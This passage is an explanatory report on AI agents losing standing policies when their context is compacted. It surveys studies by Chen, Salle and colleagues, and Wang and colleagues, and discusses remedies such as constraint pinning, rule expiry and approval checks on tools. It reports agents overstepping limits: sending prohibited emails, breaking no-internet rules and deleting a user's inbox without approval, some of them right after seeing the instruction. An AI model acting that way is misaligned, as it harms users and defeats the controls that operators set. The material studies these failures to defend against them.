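Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents keep to policies after compaction. In each test, an agent receives a policy, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and then does routine work until compaction takes place. Finally, it gets a request that would break the policy. A program checks the agent's action, so the result does not depend on another model's judgement. There were nine policies and seven models, with 189 trials under each condition:

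- With no policy, agents took the prohibited action in 47 percent of trials.
- With the policy still in view, they never did.
- After compaction, they did so in 30 percent of trials. The rate for individual models ranged from 0 to 59 percent.
- With constraint pinning, they never did.

Constraint pinning keeps the policy outside the history and puts it back, word for word, after every compaction. It added about 47 tokens.

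The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. On the five company-specific policies, GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 percent of trials with its own summaries, but in 53 percent with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93 percent with its own summaries to 13 percent with GLM's. A developer who tests an agent with one summariser therefore can't assume it will be as safe with another.

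Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the company-specific policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not exposing a customer's personal data. Models have usually learned these norms in training, so they can follow them even when the written instruction is gone. Further fine-tuning can weaken this protection because it depends on the model's weights.

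Repeated compaction raised the violation rate from zero to 78 percent over four rounds. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the policy fell from 88 to 23 percent.

### Why task scores miss the loss

Developers could easily miss this problem if they judged compaction only by whether an agent finishes its work. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) varied how often compaction occurred while agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt programs and trained small language models. GPT-5.4's scores barely changed, although its average number of compactions per run ranged from about 2 to 15. Claude Opus 4.6 was similarly stable. With frequent compaction, an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, dropped from about 0.60 to 0.38 on the research papers.

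The agents could recover most of what they needed by rereading their files. If a summary omitted a function an agent had already written, the agent could still find the code on disk. But a rule against using the internet appeared only in the original request, and a program can pass all its tests even if the agent broke that rule.

The program-building task had three such rules: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The first summary omitted 0.92 of them on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the previous one, so an omitted rule is unlikely to return. Models differed widely. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

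Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6.2 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9 percent of those about how to work and 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone.

Overall, these summaries kept 81 percent of instructions, far more than in Wang and colleagues' tests. One reason is that over a third of the instructions described features to build, which are the easiest to retain. Most of the others also concerned the work in progress, whereas Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into unrelated histories. The 81 percent figure is probably closer to what a programmer would see in practice, but the summaries lost prohibitions much more often than average.

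Omitting a rule from the summary does harm only if the agent later has reason to break it. The table compares how often agents broke omitted rules with how often they broke rules the summary had kept.

| Test | Rule omitted | Rule kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, inbox | 28 of 75 (37%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Chen, company policies and safety norms | 40% of 63 | 0 of 18 |
| Salle and colleagues, real coding sessions | 7 of 24 (29%) | 26 of 137 (19%) |
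| Salle and colleagues, building programs | 23 of 3,940 (0.6%) | 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) |

In the first two tests, the researchers designed the task so that the rule conflicted with what the agent would naturally do next. In the other two, many rules were irrelevant to the next steps, and the differences could be due to chance. Ten of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule while building programs did so before any compaction, so compaction cannot have caused those violations. The controlled tests show that losing a rule can cause harm, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

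### Choosing what to pin

Pinning is a form of selective forgetting because the agent can discard most of its history but keep the pinned rules. Someone or something has to choose which rules to pin. A user can write them into a memory file, as OpenClaw allows, or an operator can put them in the system message, a set of standing instructions that some agent software never summarises. In Chen's tests, policies in a protected system message kept their full effect after compaction.

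People may not think to do this until something goes wrong. OpenClaw saved Yue's approval rule to its memory only after it had deleted her email, much as a danger buffer stays empty until the first catastrophe.

Automatic extraction doesn't rely on the user's foresight, but it can miss rules, and those rules can still be lost when the history is summarised. Wang and colleagues' extractor did worst on instructions about which actions an agent may take, catching 88 percent of them. Such instructions include the prohibitions that matter most for safety.

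The extractor might even miss Yue's instruction. It is prompted to record only instructions that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later, and to leave out doubtful cases. It could easily treat "Don't action until I tell you to" as part of a single request about one inbox. Wang and colleagues did not check this, because their inbox experiment tested a repeated instruction instead of the extractor.

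Recording doubtful cases would catch more rules but would also pin some one-off requests. The retention score would not measure these errors, because it counts only how many of the inserted instructions appear on the list. The chat histories contained about 257 user messages each, so wrongly recording 2 percent of them would add about five false rules per history.

### Withdrawing a rule that has expired

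Wang and colleagues define a standing instruction as one that applies until the user changes or cancels it, or until its purpose ends. However, their extractor only adds rules to the list and has no step for removing them.

Suppose a user tells an agent not to restart a server until a data migration is complete, and the extractor pins this rule. The next day, the user reports that the migration has finished. The extractor doesn't record this because it isn't a standing instruction, and the next summary might leave it out. If it does and the server then fails, the agent sees only the old rule and does not restart the server, even though the rule no longer applies.

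The list could store the condition that ends each rule and keep any message that meets it. In Yue's case, it would record her approval, and which emails it covered, next to the instruction to wait. The condition can be a date when the user gives one, such as "until Friday". But deleting every rule unused for a month would remove emergency rules along with expired ones, as Monolith's inactivity timer would.

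The agent also needs information about who has the authority to withdraw a rule. It might read a forwarded email announcing that the company has dropped its spending limit, when the email refers to another department or an earlier year. Chen argues that a model cannot reliably identify a genuine policy change from conversation text alone, and that operators need a separate, trusted way to make such changes. They could, for example, edit the pinned rules on a settings page that the agent can read but not change.

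### Rules that accumulate or conflict

Without a way to remove rules, the list keeps growing, and the agent may overlook the relevant rule or apply one that no longer fits. At first, this is a greater risk than running out of space, since 100 rules at 47 tokens each would take up 4,700 tokens, less than 5 percent of a 100,000-token window.

Chen found no violations in 60 trials when the relevant policy was pinned alongside 15 others. With so few trials, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 5 percent, and an agent that works for months could collect far more than 16 rules. In a separate test, agents with pinned policies completed 99 percent of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company. So pinning did not make the agents too cautious when the rules were current, but Chen did not test lists containing expired rules.

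Rules can also contradict each other. One of Wang and colleagues' 15 test instructions tells the agent to make changes without asking for confirmation, and another tells it to wait for approval before every change. They tested these separately, but one person might well give both, the first while clearing out log files and the second before dealing with email. The extractor removes duplicates, but it would keep both instructions because they differ.

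Following the newest rule would let a casual "just do it" cancel an important safeguard. Following the strictest rule would protect the email, but the agent would keep asking about log files, and the user could never relax a rule. Recording what each instruction covers would resolve this case, since "just do it" could apply to log files and the safeguard to email. When the scope is unclear, the agent could ask the user, because an extra question does far less harm than a wrongly deleted inbox.

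The software can enforce the rule itself for actions that are hard to undo. In Wang and colleagues' inbox test, the deletion tool didn't require separate approval. If the user had had to confirm each batch on another screen, the agent could not have deleted anything on its own, even if the summary had left out the instruction. This would also have prevented the 13 cases in which the agent had just seen the instruction and deleted emails anyway. Such checks suit clear-cut actions like deleting or paying, but are much harder to build for instructions that call for judgement, such as which sources to trust.
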